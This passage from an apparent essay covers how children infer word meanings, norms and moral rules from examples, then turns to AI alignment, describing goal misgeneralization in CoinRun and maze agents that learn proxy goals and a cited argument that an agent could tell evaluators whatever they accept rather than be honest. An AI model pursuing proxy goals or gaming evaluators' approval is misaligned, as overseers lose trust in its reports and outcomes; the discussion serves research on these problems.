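The model's predictions closely matched the 15 average ratings, although Bass and colleagues fitted two of its settings to those same averages. They also excluded 462 people for reasons that included misremembering what the teacher knew or showed. The results therefore describe people who noticed what the teacher left out, which many people may not do in everyday life.

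Accounting for the time and effort that teaching takes changes what a learner should infer from an omission. A helpful teacher with little time might show the weather function and skip the beep. A learner who ignored the time limit would conclude that the device doesn't beep, when the teacher only thought the beep wasn't worth mentioning. An employee could make the same mistake with a manager who lists only the three most important requirements for a report.

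Children judge teachers this way from an early age. Bass and colleagues describe earlier work by Gweon and others in which six- and seven-year-olds rated a teacher who showed one function of a toy as less helpful when the toy had other functions than when it had only that one. The demonstration was the same both times, so the children were judging what the teacher had left out. Even four-year-olds preferred the teacher who showed everything when they could choose between two teachers.

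In both studies, the children and adults could compare the demonstration with what the device really did, but learners often lack that information. A learner who relies on the teacher for it cannot tell that the teacher left something out, and will discover the omission only by exploring, which a trusted demonstration discourages.

Learning is harder when the teacher wants to mislead, because true examples can still point to the wrong hypothesis. A teacher could make someone believe that "dog" means "Dalmatian" by showing them only Dalmatians. Shafto, Goodman and Frank note that a famous proof by Mark Gold (1967), which seemed to show that nobody could learn a human language from examples alone, assumes that an adversary selects the examples. Learning is considerably easier if the examples are random.

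Pedagogical inference can also go wrong when the speaker means well, because the learner may mistake a casual remark for a lesson. For example, a parent might say "dog" because a Dalmatian happens to be walking past. In the example with three pictures and equal priors, a learner who assumed that the parent chose at random from the things the word covers would be 55% sure that it meant "Dalmatian", while one who assumed a perfect teacher would be wrongly certain of it. A machine that treats people as teachers runs the same risk whenever they aren't trying to teach it anything.

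## Reading the speaker's intention from gaze, emotion and contrast

Children can work out what a speaker means even when the speaker is not choosing examples to teach them. When a parent remarks "nice dog" to a neighbour, the parent is probably looking at the Dalmatian, and a child who follows the parent's gaze can tell which animal the remark is about. Michael Tomasello, in *The social-pragmatic theory of word learning*, argues that children who are good at working out other people's intentions do not need special biases about words. In many of the experiments he relies on, nobody is trying to teach the children a word.

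### Where the speaker is looking

Adults often name one toy while a child is looking at another. Children who linked each new word to whatever they were looking at would then learn the wrong meaning. In 1991, Dare Baldwin used made-up names such as "toma" to test whether infants aged 16 to 19 months make this mistake. According to I-LABS's *Connecting Words to Objects*, a training module from the University of Washington, all the infants did well when they and the adult looked at the same toy. When the adult named a toy that the infant was not looking at, only the older infants linked the name to that toy.

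*Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference* (Baldwin, 1993) made the same comparison with 48 infants in three age groups. Afterwards, half heard questions such as "Where's the peri?" The other half heard "Where's the one you like?", to check that infants were not just choosing a favourite. Those aged 14 to 15 months failed to learn names even for toys they were already looking at. Only those aged 18 to 19 months found the right toy when they and the adult had been looking at different toys. Only about eight infants in each age group answered the question about the name, so the exact age is uncertain, but both studies found the change at around a year and a half.

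In *Moving Word Learning to a Novel Space*, Samuelson, Kucker and Spencer describe another 1993 experiment by Baldwin. Toddlers of about 20 months played with two new toys, one on each side of a table. The experimenter put each toy in an opaque bucket on its own side, looked into one bucket and said "Modi!", but then let the child examine the toy from the other bucket first. When the experimenter later asked for the modi, the toddlers chose the toy from the bucket she had looked into 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A learner that paired the word with the next toy to appear would have chosen the other toy.

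### What the speaker was trying to do

In *Learning Words in Nonostensive Contexts* (Tomasello and Barton, 1994), an adult told 24-month-olds "Let's find the gazzer" and searched among five toys that had no familiar names. Sometimes she found the toy at once and looked delighted. At other times she picked up two other toys and put them back with disappointment before finding the right one. The children learned the word equally well both ways, as Tomasello and Akhtar (1995) report in *Two-Year-Olds Use Pragmatic Cues to Differentiate Reference to Objects and Actions*, and 18-month-olds later did the same. In another version, the adult went to get a toy that the children knew was in a toy barn, but the barn was locked. The children still learned the word for that toy, though they never saw it between hearing the word and taking the test.

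Tomasello and Barton also tested verbs. For example, the adult said she was going to "twang" Big Bird, then did two things to the toy, saying "There!" after the intended action and "Woops!" after the accidental one. Tabaldo reports in *Children's Use of Intentionality Cues in Verb Learning* that no child reproduced the accidental action when asked to show the verb, whichever action came first.

Tabaldo wanted to test a simpler explanation of this result, that two-year-olds might copy the deliberate action because it stands out, without having worked out what the verb means. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello had found in 1998 that infants of 14 to 18 months prefer to copy an action followed by "There!" over one followed by "Woops!", even with no new verb to learn. Tabaldo had children point to one of two videos instead of acting anything out, and they chose the deliberate action exactly half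 the time. There were only eight children, and they tended to point to whichever video came last, so this study is weak evidence for either explanation.

Tomasello and Akhtar controlled for such preferences in an experiment with 36 children who were about 27 months old. An adult dropped or catapulted an unfamiliar toy and exclaimed "Modi!", which could name the toy or the action. Some children had already played with the toy in other ways, so only the action was new. Others had already seen the action done with other toys, so only the toy was new. A control group went through the same steps but did not hear the word until the adult asked, "Can you show me modi?"

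| What was new when the adult said "Modi!" | Took it for the action | Took it for the toy | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| The toy | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Control group | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The children apparently assumed that people comment on what is new. In the second experiment, the adult said the word either after setting up the apparatus for the child's turn or while holding up the toy. Children took it to mean the action in the first case and the toy in the second. If children do expect new words to name whole objects, a small change in what the adult does can override that expectation.

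### "Not the red one"

Sometimes a speaker contrasts a new word with one the child already knows. Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, asked nursery-school teachers to use the word "chromium" for olive green without appearing to teach it. While setting up for snacks, a teacher might take a child aside, point out two trays and say, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." After a pilot with 14 three- and four-year-olds, Carey and Bartlett ran a longer study, reported in *Remembering New Words*. A week or so after hearing the word, 8 of 19 three-year-olds picked the right object out of nine, compared with about two expected by guessing. Ten weeks later the children heard the word twice more, and after another week or so 10 of the 19 succeeded.

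The mention of red implies that "chromium" is a colour word and not, say, a word for trays. A child could have fetched the right tray without learning this, because only one of the two was not red, so the evidence of learning has to come from the later test. More than half of the children failed that test the first time, which suggests that contrast can convey a meaning in a single sentence without making the child remember it.

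### Inferring the intention and the vocabulary together

Someone who knows what a speaker is talking about can easily learn the words, and someone who knows the words can usually tell what the speaker is talking about. A beginner knows neither. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Using Speakers' Referential Intentions to Model Early Cross-Situational Word Learning*, built a model that works out both at once. It receives a corpus *C*, a series of situations that each consist of the words *W* someone said and the objects *O* in view. It looks for the lexicon *L*, a list of pairs of words and objects, with the highest posterior probability:

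$$P(L \mid C) \propto P(L) \prod_{s \in C}\; \sum_{I_s \subseteq O_s} P(W_s \mid I_s, L)\, P(I_s \mid O_s)$$

The prior P(*L*) falls exponentially with the number of pairs, so the model adds a pair only if it helps explain what people said. The speaker's intention, *I*, is the set of objects the speaker wants to talk about in situation *s*. The learner can't observe it, so the model adds up the probabilities for every possible intention, including the intention to talk about nothing in view. Each word is either a name the speaker chose for one of the intended objects or a word from the rest of the vocabulary, such as "look" or "the", used for some other reason.

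Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum tested the model on two roughly ten-minute recordings of mothers playing with infants who could not yet talk. For each utterance, they listed by hand the objects the infant could see. They compared the model with several others that only measure how often words and objects occur together. The strongest of these came from machine translation and treats words and objects as if they were two languages.

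| | Learned pairs that were correct | Correct pairs that it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Raw co-occurrence count | 6% | 26% |
| Translation model | 15% | 38% |
| Joint model of intention and lexicon | 67% | 47% |

The joint model's main advantage is that it can leave words unpaired with any object. A model that counts co-occurrences has to account for words like "look" and "the", and will pair many of them with whatever toy is often on the floor. The joint model can attribute such words to other causes, and can treat an utterance as unrelated to the toys. It still made mistakes, such as pairing "put" with a ring and "hiphop" with a mirror. It was also better than the other models at guessing which object a mother was talking about, though by a smaller margin. The test covers only about twenty minutes of play, but the advantage held when the modellers varied the settings.

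The model also tends to learn one name per object, although it has no built-in rule of mutual exclusivity. If a bird could be called either "bird" or "dax", speakers would use each name about half the time. The probability that a child would hear ten speakers call it "bird" and none call it "dax" would then be about 1 in 1,000. This is the size principle applied to names instead of objects.

Gaze would enter the model through the term P(*I* | *O*), the probability of each intention before the learner considers the words. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum had no record of gaze, so they made all intentions equally likely. Suppose a speaker says "peri" three times with the same two new toys in view. Both toys have co-occurred with the word three times, so counting can't tell the child which one is the peri. But if the child thinks speakers look at the toy they are naming four times out of five, one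 glance makes the child 80% sure. A second glance at the same toy raises this to 94% and a third to 98%.

The model reproduced Baldwin's result with the buckets, but only after the modellers specified which toy the experimenter meant. So it explains how a child could use a speaker's intention to learn a word, but not how the child infers that intention from the speaker's gaze.

### Attention and memory instead of mind-reading

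In *Knowledge as Process*, Smith, Colunga and Yoshida suggest that children may not need to infer a speaker's intention to learn what a word means. They point to well-documented evidence that when a cue has often accompanied something in the past, it makes adults notice that thing faster and learn more about it. If following an adult's eyes has usually led an infant to the thing the adult then names, the infant will come to attend to that thing when it hears a word. The infant would learn the right meaning without any idea of what the adult was thinking.

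Samuelson and Smith (1998), in *Memory and attention make smart word learning*, applied this idea to a striking finding on the other side. In the original experiment, by Akhtar, Carpenter and Tomasello, children played with four toys, one of them while an adult was away. When she came back, looked towards all four and exclaimed "There's a modi!", the children took her to mean the toy that was new to her, though not to them. Samuelson and Smith repeated the procedure with 48 children aged 18 to 28 months, but made one toy stand out by changing the setting, which had nothing to do with what the adult knew. They got similar results, so the children in both experiments may simply have remembered the odd toy out. Diesendruck, Markson and colleagues later answered that two-year-olds in such experiments are sensitive to what the speaker intends.

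Samuelson and colleagues offer a similar account of the buckets. They suggest that a child who has played with a toy on the left remembers it there, so hearing a word while looking left brings that toy to mind. They repeated the task with 24 children aged 17 to 20 months, who chose the right toy 73% of the time. Another group, for whom the toys swapped sides during the play beforehand, did no better than chance. Samuelson and colleagues argue that the swap should not matter to a child who understands what the experimenter means. But a child who understands that the experimenter is naming the toy in the bucket still has to remember which toy that is, and the swap makes this harder.

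Another of their experiments is harder to explain by intention. After children had seen each toy four times on its own side, the experimenter put one on the opposite side, pointed at it and said its name. The children mostly gave the name to the toy they had seen in that place before, which was now out of view. A child following the experimenter's intention would surely have chosen the toy she was pointing at.

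Pomiechowska and Csibra found in *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds* that infants used an adult's pointing to work out what a new word meant, but used her grasping only if she had first signalled that she was communicating with them. Both gestures draw attention to an object, so if attention alone were enough, both should have worked equally well. A defender of association could reply that infants hear names more often with pointing than with grasping. It is hard to tell whether infants are reading intentions or relying on associations, because adults ordinarily look at, point to and name the same things. The two explanations should predict different behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where knowing only which cues have worked before would not help a learner.

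### Learning across situations

A learner with no social cues can still compare the situations in which a word is used. If someone says "peri" when a whisk and a funnel are in view, and again when a whisk and a sponge are in view, the whisk is the best guess. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning, and both adults and infants can do it in the laboratory. Trueswell and colleagues (2016) doubt that it works as well outside the laboratory, because real scenes offer too many possible meanings for a learner to track.

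Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, tested how far a neural network can learn words from the images they occur with. They used 2,441 hours of video from cameras worn by 48 children, and matched each utterance with the video frame nearest its midpoint. They trained the network to give similar internal representations to words and images that occurred together, without any information about gaze, gestures or grammar. They then tested it on 60 common nouns by showing it four photographs of different objects and a word for one of them. The best network chose the correct photograph 81.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

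The image-processing part of that network had already been trained on about 1.7 billion internet pictures. When Frank, Tan and colleagues replaced it with one trained only on the children's videos, accuracy was far lower, though still above chance. The original network had in effect learned what counts as the same kind of thing before it was trained on any names, which is the role that the whole-object and shape biases play for a child.

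Most of what the network learned came from a small part of the recordings. Frank, Tan and colleagues used a commercial AI model to judge whether each utterance referred to something visible in the frame, and found that about 10% did. Training on these alone raised accuracy to 88.8%, while training only on the rest lowered it dramatically. So a learner that could pick out these utterances would do better with a tenth of the data than with all of it. Gaze and pointing could help a child pick them out, but probably not as well as the AI model, which could already interpret the words.

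The network also learned on a different schedule from children. It began to pick up words from very little data and then improved gradually, while children know few of these words at their first birthday and then learn them very fast. Frank, Tan and colleagues speculate that children may speed up because they get better at social inference, or because their memory, attention and vision improve.

A learner that sees well and has enough recordings can therefore learn most common nouns from co-occurrence. Co-occurrence remains less promising for verbs, which children probably need more help from language to learn. The recordings may also contain more social information than they seem to, since a camera on a child's head films what the child turns towards and what adults hold up.

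### Which object, or how far the word extends

Nearly all of this evidence concerns which object a word refers to. Baldwin's infants had to pick out the toy that the adult had named, but they did not have to pick out other toys of the same kind. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum assumed that every name stands for a basic-level category. The 2026 network had to recognize new pictures of an object, but choosing a dog from among unrelated objects does not require telling dogs from wolves.

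A speaker who calls Max a "fep" is equally likely to look at Max whether the word means "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal", so by Bayes' rule the glance doesn't change the odds between these meanings. The same is true of pointing, and of "There!" after an action. The child can use these cues to identify the example, but still needs the size principle or a prior bias to generalize from it.

Cues to what is new in a situation narrow a word's meaning a little further, because they separate words for objects from words for actions. Contrast narrows it more. A child who hears "not the red one" can infer that "chromium" names a colour other than red, but not whether it also covers lime green. The adult's disappointed search for the gazzer may also provide contrast. If she rejects a toy because it isn't a gazzer, the word doesn't cover that toy. But she might be looking for one particular gazzer and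 reject the others, so her disappointment alone doesn't show whether the word covers the toys she rejects.

### Correction

The most direct evidence about a word's limits is someone saying that it does not apply to something. In the example with eight animals, a learner who has seen one Dalmatian called a fep is 36% sure that the word means "Dalmatian". If an adult then says that a poodle is not a fep, this rules out both "dog" and "animal", and the learner can be certain. Seeing six Dalmatians in a row called feps raised the probability only to 96%.

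Real corrections are less reliable. If a child points at a poodle and calls it a fep, a parent who says "no" might mean "don't touch it." Suppose the learner thinks adults say "no" to 95% of wrong uses and 5% of right ones. One "no" then raises the probability of "Dalmatian" from 36% to 92%, about as much as seeing five Dalmatians would. Unlike the size principle, this inference doesn't depend on how anyone chose the examples.

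The effect of a correction depends on which case the adult corrects. If the adult says that a cat is not a fep, this rules out only the meaning "animal", and the chance that a poodle is a fep falls only slightly, from 64% to 60%. Silence can also be evidence. If adults let half of all mistakes pass, a child who calls a poodle a fep and hears no objection should raise their estimate of that chance from 64% to 78%.

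Children seem to understand that there are right and wrong ways to do things. Rakoczy and Tomasello (2009) describe experiments in which children watched someone break the rules of a game and objected without prompting, for instance by saying "That's wrong!" Correction relies on this understanding, but children usually learn what words mean without being systematically corrected.

Correction also catches overly broad meanings better than overly narrow ones. A child who thinks "dog" covers cats will sooner or later call a cat a dog, and someone may object. But if the child thinks "dog" means "Dalmatian", they will say nothing when a poodle walks past, so nobody will notice an error to correct. The child can fix this mistake only by hearing an adult call a poodle a dog. The same holds for an employee who has wrongly concluded that reports must be short. The manager sees acceptable short reports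 and has no reason to mention that a long one would have been welcome.

Even when a correction comes, it may be ambiguous. If the manager rejects a long, informal report with "not like this", the employee can't tell whether the problem is the length or the tone. "Not the chatty one, the formal one" makes it clear that the problem is the tone, for the same reason that "not the red one" worked in the nursery school.

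## Whether people learn moral rules the way they learn words

Parents correct what children do as well as what they say. A child who hears "no" after pulling the cat's tail has one example of a rule and has to work out whether it also covers pulling the dog's tail, or watching while a brother pulls the cat's. Adults rarely explain how far such rules extend, yet people end up drawing fine distinctions. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. But most also think it is wrong to save the five by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. These judgments fit the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as worse when it is the means to a good outcome than when it is a side effect.

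Nativists such as the legal scholar John Mikhail argue that children get too little evidence to learn distinctions like this one, so people must have an innate moral grammar. Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, replies that children need only three examples to infer that a new word means Dalmatians rather than dogs in general, and that they could learn moral rules by the same kind of inference.

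### Doing and allowing

A rule can forbid only causing an outcome, or it can also forbid allowing it. Psychologists call the first kind act-based ("Don't put mud on the carpet") and the second consequence-based ("Don't let there be mud on the carpet"). In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) tested which kind people infer by showing them sample violations of a rule and asking them to judge other cases. According to a blog post, *Learning social rules* (2016), when every sample showed someone causing something to happen, participants extended the rule to other actions with similar results, but not to people who had failed to prevent such a result. They applied the rule to omissions only if the samples included some. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) add that a single sample of someone intentionally causing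 the outcome was enough for participants to infer an act-based rule.

Nichols and colleagues explain this with the size principle. Anyone who puts mud on the carpet breaks both rules, but someone who leaves it there breaks only the wide one, so the narrow rule has fewer possible violations. Suppose three out of four violations of the wide rule are failures to prevent or remove the mud. If the wide rule were right and adults picked violations at random, only a quarter of their examples would show someone putting mud on the carpet. If the narrow rule were right, all of them would. Each such example therefore favours the narrow rule by a factor of 4, and three together favour it by a factor of 64. But if a child once gets into trouble for leaving the mud there, the narrow rule is wrong.

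Children seem to get one-sided evidence about rules. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, notes that in recorded conversations adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. But adults react to the violations they notice rather than picking examples at random, and a child tracking mud indoors is easier to notice than one walking past it. If adults notice every child who brings in mud but only one in ten who leaves it there, then 77% of their scoldings will be about bringing it in, even under the wide rule. Three such scoldings would favour the narrow rule by a factor of only 2.2. A learner who assumed the examples were random would be far too confident that leaving the mud is fine. This error matters because, as May points out, many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and unwashed dishes.

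In Lopez's example, a child may get a harsher telling-off for taking another child's cookie than for refusing to share. The child has to learn that both acts are wrong and that taking the cookie is worse. The size principle, as Nichols and colleagues use it, helps a learner decide which acts break a rule but not how serious each violation is.

### Why one example may be enough

With the numbers above, a learner who initially found both rules equally likely would be only 80% sure of the narrow one after a single example. If people draw a firm conclusion from one violation, they probably expected a narrow rule to begin with. That expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest it is an overhypothesis learned from earlier rules. Most of those rules were narrow, so people expect the next one to be narrow too.

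They tested this by teaching adults several rules and then a new one. Participants who had learned three wide rules were more likely than those who had learned three narrow ones to think the new rule also forbade allowing an outcome. Three wide rules had more effect than one. In a third study, participants who had read about laws that punish people even for accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents. Kemp and colleagues' marble model would predict this pattern if each rule is treated as a bag and its violations as marbles.

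The studies show that adults can quickly revise their expectations about rules, but not where those expectations came from, since an innate bias might be just as easy to revise. The account also assumes that learners can already tell doing from allowing and accidents from intended acts, so it doesn't explain where those concepts come from. Some of the nativists' harder cases, such as the duty to rescue and the ban on taking unreasonable risks, seem to require more than choosing between a smaller and a larger set of violations.

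### Whom a rule covers

Rules also differ in whom they bind. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an anthropologist's report that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. Many psychologists attribute such rules to a tribal bias, an automatic tendency to treat what a group does as a rule for that group alone. Partington and colleagues tested whether the size principle could explain them instead.

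In one study, 480 adults saw an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and said that each was breaking a rule. Participants judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking it, and then whether a visitor of a third kind was. The researchers varied how much of the island's population belonged to the group in the video. If that group was small and the rule covered everyone, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all four violations to come from that group.

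| Size of the group in the video | Unbiased Bayesian learner: rule covers everyone | Adults who applied it to the other group | Adults who applied it to the visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | 0.2% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 53% |

The second column shows what the size formula predicts with four examples and equal priors. Adults restricted the rule more when the group was smaller. A tribal bias cannot explain this, because both groups wore ribbons equally often on every island. But adults applied the rule to everyone far more often than the formula predicts, which Partington and colleagues attribute to a prior preference for inclusive rules.

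However, no single prior preference fits all the figures. Moving from the 80% island to the 20% island should lower the odds of an inclusive rule by a factor of 256, whatever a learner's prior, but the odds that adults extended the rule to the other group fell by a factor of about 2.4. Part of the gap may come from averaging over people with different priors, or from careless answers. Still, as with nouns, the evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its exponential size.

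In a second study with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds used the group sizes much as adults did, but five- and six-year-olds usually applied the rule to everyone, regardless of the evidence. If anything, the younger children extended the rule too widely, which is the opposite of what a deep-rooted tribal bias would produce.

### What a list of rules leaves out

People also have to decide what to do when no rule mentions a case. In 2018, Nichols and Gaus devised an experiment in which participants read about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 80 adults in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*. Half read that mice may visit the red and yellow barns, and the rest read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated how permissible it was to visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 1.9 after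 the two permissions and 5.7 after the two prohibitions.

Learners infer this from how the teacher chose the examples. A helpful teacher would list the exceptions if mice could go almost anywhere, and the permitted barns if they could go almost nowhere. As with the toy that squeaked, the conclusion depends on the assumption that the teacher left nothing out.

Adults and children can also interpret the same kind of rule differently. Another 40 adults read that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns, and on average they thought the green one was not forbidden. Children aged four to six concluded from rules of this kind that a place the rule left out was forbidden. A parent who says "you have to play in the living room" may therefore convey a stricter rule to a child than to another adult.

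### One confident action

Children have to recognize that a rule exists before they can work out how far it extends. An adult who stirs tea anticlockwise may be following a custom or just a personal habit. Butler (2015) compares telling these apart to learning a category from examples, since the child has to decide how much of what one person did would apply to others.

Three-year-olds tend to assume that what an adult does follows a rule. In Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), an adult performed an unfamiliar action with an object in front of them, without saying that this was how one should do it. If the adult seemed to know the action already, rather than to be making it up on the spot, the children later objected when a puppet did something else. They did so whether or not the adult had presented the action as a lesson. In Butler's experiment, three-year-olds also objected with or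 without a lesson, but after a lesson they kept objecting for longer as one person after another did things differently. Schmidt and others showed in 2016 that three-year-olds will infer a rule, and enforce it, even when the adult has given no sign that one exists.

Children infer a requirement for everybody from one person's action, an over-extension that the size principle would not predict. This is often a reasonable guess with tools and games, because most of what adults do confidently with them is customary. The guess is wrong when the adult is only expressing a preference.

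Children also copy steps that serve no purpose, which psychologists call over-imitation. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included some useless prodding in the demonstration. When the box was transparent, so that they could see the prodding did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left it out but the children kept doing it. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) found that children went on copying needless steps even after training in how to spot them. Children may misunderstand how the box works, or they may think the extra steps are part of the proper way to open it. Kenward (2012) supported the second explanation by showing that preschoolers protested when a puppet skipped a needless step.

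Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) found that preschoolers copied a whole sequence of actions more often when an adult claimed to know how a toy worked than when she claimed not to. A step that a competent teacher includes probably matters. The same reasoning led children to conclude that a toy had no functions beyond the one they were shown.

When children over-imitate, they add requirements that the adult never intended, so their idea of an acceptable performance becomes too narrow. They then hold too many people to it. An employee who did the same would copy the manager's odd date format along with the report's structure, and scold colleagues who wrote the date differently.

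### Learning a rule and judging it

Even if a learner infers exactly the rule its teachers had in mind, the rule may be a bad one. *Learning social rules* accepts that it makes sense to learn arbitrary rules and laws narrowly, but argues that moral rules should not be arbitrary. People can ask what a rule is for, extend it to other cases where it would serve the same purpose, and close loopholes that defeat that purpose. A law that lets men but not women vote is arbitrary, because it is hard to think of a purpose for voting that applies only to men.

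A learner who relied on the size principle and had heard only of men voting would infer that only men may vote. In many societies, it would have been right about what its teachers intended. In *Rational Rules* (2021), which grew out of these experiments, Nichols claims only that people learn rules by rational methods and that some central moral rules help them achieve common goals, and allows that people can adopt more inclusive rules if they get different evidence.

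May doubts that moral views actually improve this way. American attitudes to gay people changed across age groups and religious denominations within a few decades, and he doubts the cause was an authority telling people that familiar rules covered gay people too. He thinks a larger factor was that people found out their own children and friends were gay, and could not consistently accept them while rejecting other gay people. This did not require anyone to supply new examples of rule violations. Adults also use more than examples when they reason about exceptions to rules. Levine (2024) proposes that people sometimes decide whether breaking a rule is acceptable by imagining what everyone affected would agree to.

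### How values differ from words

English speakers settle what "dog" means, so if they all call poodles dogs, a learner who does the same cannot be wrong. Agreement doesn't settle whether a moral rule is right. A reader of Lopez's essay gives the example of an ancient Israelite who learns that the law prescribes stoning for certain sexual offences. The Israelite is right about the law, but if their moral beliefs come only from this kind of learning, they have no way to discover that the punishment is unjust.

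The best answer for AI alignment is that a machine usually needs to learn what people want it to do, not discover moral truth. As with word meanings, people are authorities on what they want, though they can be mistaken. They also give plenty of feedback. Parents seldom explain moral rules to young children, but they do say "no" and "don't", whereas children learn most words without systematic correction.

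Perception helps less in learning values than in learning words. Dalmatians look alike, but lying, queue-jumping and underpaying an employee have little in common visually. Children still learn words such as "promise" and "joke", whose examples don't look alike either, because they share needs, emotions and a way of life with the people who use those words. A machine may have to learn the same categories from what people write about them, so the lack of visual similarity is a bigger problem for a machine than for a child.

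Disagreement is a harder problem, though a learner can use it as evidence about whether a claim holds everywhere. May retells an example from Nichols in which an Australian child, who knows that July is in winter, hears people in films call it a summer month and works out that July's season depends on where you are. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people reason similarly about morality, using the degree of consensus to judge whether a moral claim is true for everyone or only relative to some group. So disagreement need not stop a machine from learning accurately who values what, but the machine would still have to decide how to act. Two countries can use "football" for different games without conflict, but neighbours who disagree about allowing dogs in a shared garden cannot both have their way.

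People can also be wrong about their own values. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a survey of moral opinions and secretly reversed the meaning of some of the statements they had just rated. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally said. A machine could learn values from what people choose instead of how they explain themselves, just as children learn the word "game" from how people use it, though hardly anyone can define it. But choices are a less reliable guide to values than usage is to meaning, because how people use a word largely determines what it means, while someone who buys cigarettes every day may sincerely want to stop smoking.

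### Understanding a goal without adopting it

A learner who can tell which things are feps has fully learned the word, but a learner can understand a goal without adopting it. A con artist may understand exactly what a victim wants and have no intention of providing it, and an employee may know what kind of report the manager has in mind and still not bother to write it. Every mechanism described so far concerns what the learner comes to believe about the teacher's meaning, and none guarantees that the learner will act on it.

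For people, the strongest reply is that knowing a rule and being motivated to follow it usually come together. Nichols (2021) argues in *Is It Rational to Be Moral?*, a chapter of *Rational Rules*, that representing a rule in the most basic way automatically brings some motivation to follow it, even if the rule has nothing to do with morality. The three-year-olds are consistent with this, since they objected to the puppet's behaviour without prompting. But Nichols explains the motivation by saying that humans are built to follow rules, which gives no reason to expect the same of a machine.

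Friedl and colleagues' proof about honest agents shows why the gap matters. An agent that reports whatever its evaluators would accept needs to understand them very well. A better grasp of what they mean by "honest" would not make it honest, and might help it please them.

It is still useful for a machine to understand the intended concept, because developers can hardly train a system to pursue a goal it can't represent. If the system already has the concept, the training examples only have to pick it out rather than build it from nothing, just as a child who already distinguishes Dalmatians from other dogs needs only a few examples to learn their name. But Friedl and colleagues' result suggests that even then, the examples may fail to pick out the right concept.

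## What AI systems do when training leaves the goal ambiguous

A developer can reward exactly the right outcome throughout training and still produce a system that pursues something else. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and tries to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

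The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. "Go right" was a proxy goal, meaning a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in some new situations.

Even a player who couldn't see coins would run into many of them while moving through a level. In a replication reported in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a network trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

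"Go to the wall" would also have fitted the training levels, so Langosco and colleagues built test levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The network reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Yet the part of the network that predicts future reward, which guides the training of the part that chooses moves, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Having a coin in view made no discernible difference to these predictions. So in a single training run, the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, with one moving right and the other valuing positions near the wall.

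### What breaks the tie

Training by reward makes a network more likely to repeat whatever led to reward. If two goals call for the same moves in every training level, they explain the rewards equally well, and only the network's biases can favour one over the other. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to favour goals that depend on simpler features or that offer more frequent signs of progress. In one of their mazes, the network earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network went out of its way to collect every key, though half were useless.

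In another maze, the reward was always a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the network usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials). Toddlers with a shape bias would probably have chosen the line. Both choices fit the training, so neither is a mistake unless someone specifies whether color or shape was intended.

A child can also consider why an adult chose an example, but ordinary reward training has no equivalent. A helpful teacher who meant "get the coin" would have moved the coin around, and one who meant "go right" would have left it out of some levels. A learner who expected this and saw neither could at least tell that the goal was uncertain.

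More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the network then went for coins anywhere. But a few exceptions are not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, it kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

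### Making rare cases count

In mazes of this kind, a few training examples separate the goals, but they have little effect on average reward. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point and lies in the corner in 999 of 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.999 points. A mouse that looks for the cheese, but gets lost once in every 200 attempts whatever the maze, averages 0.995.

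| | Average loss in training | Average loss in the worst maze |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that goes to the corner | 0.001 | 1 |
| Mouse that looks for the cheese | 0.005 | 0.005 |

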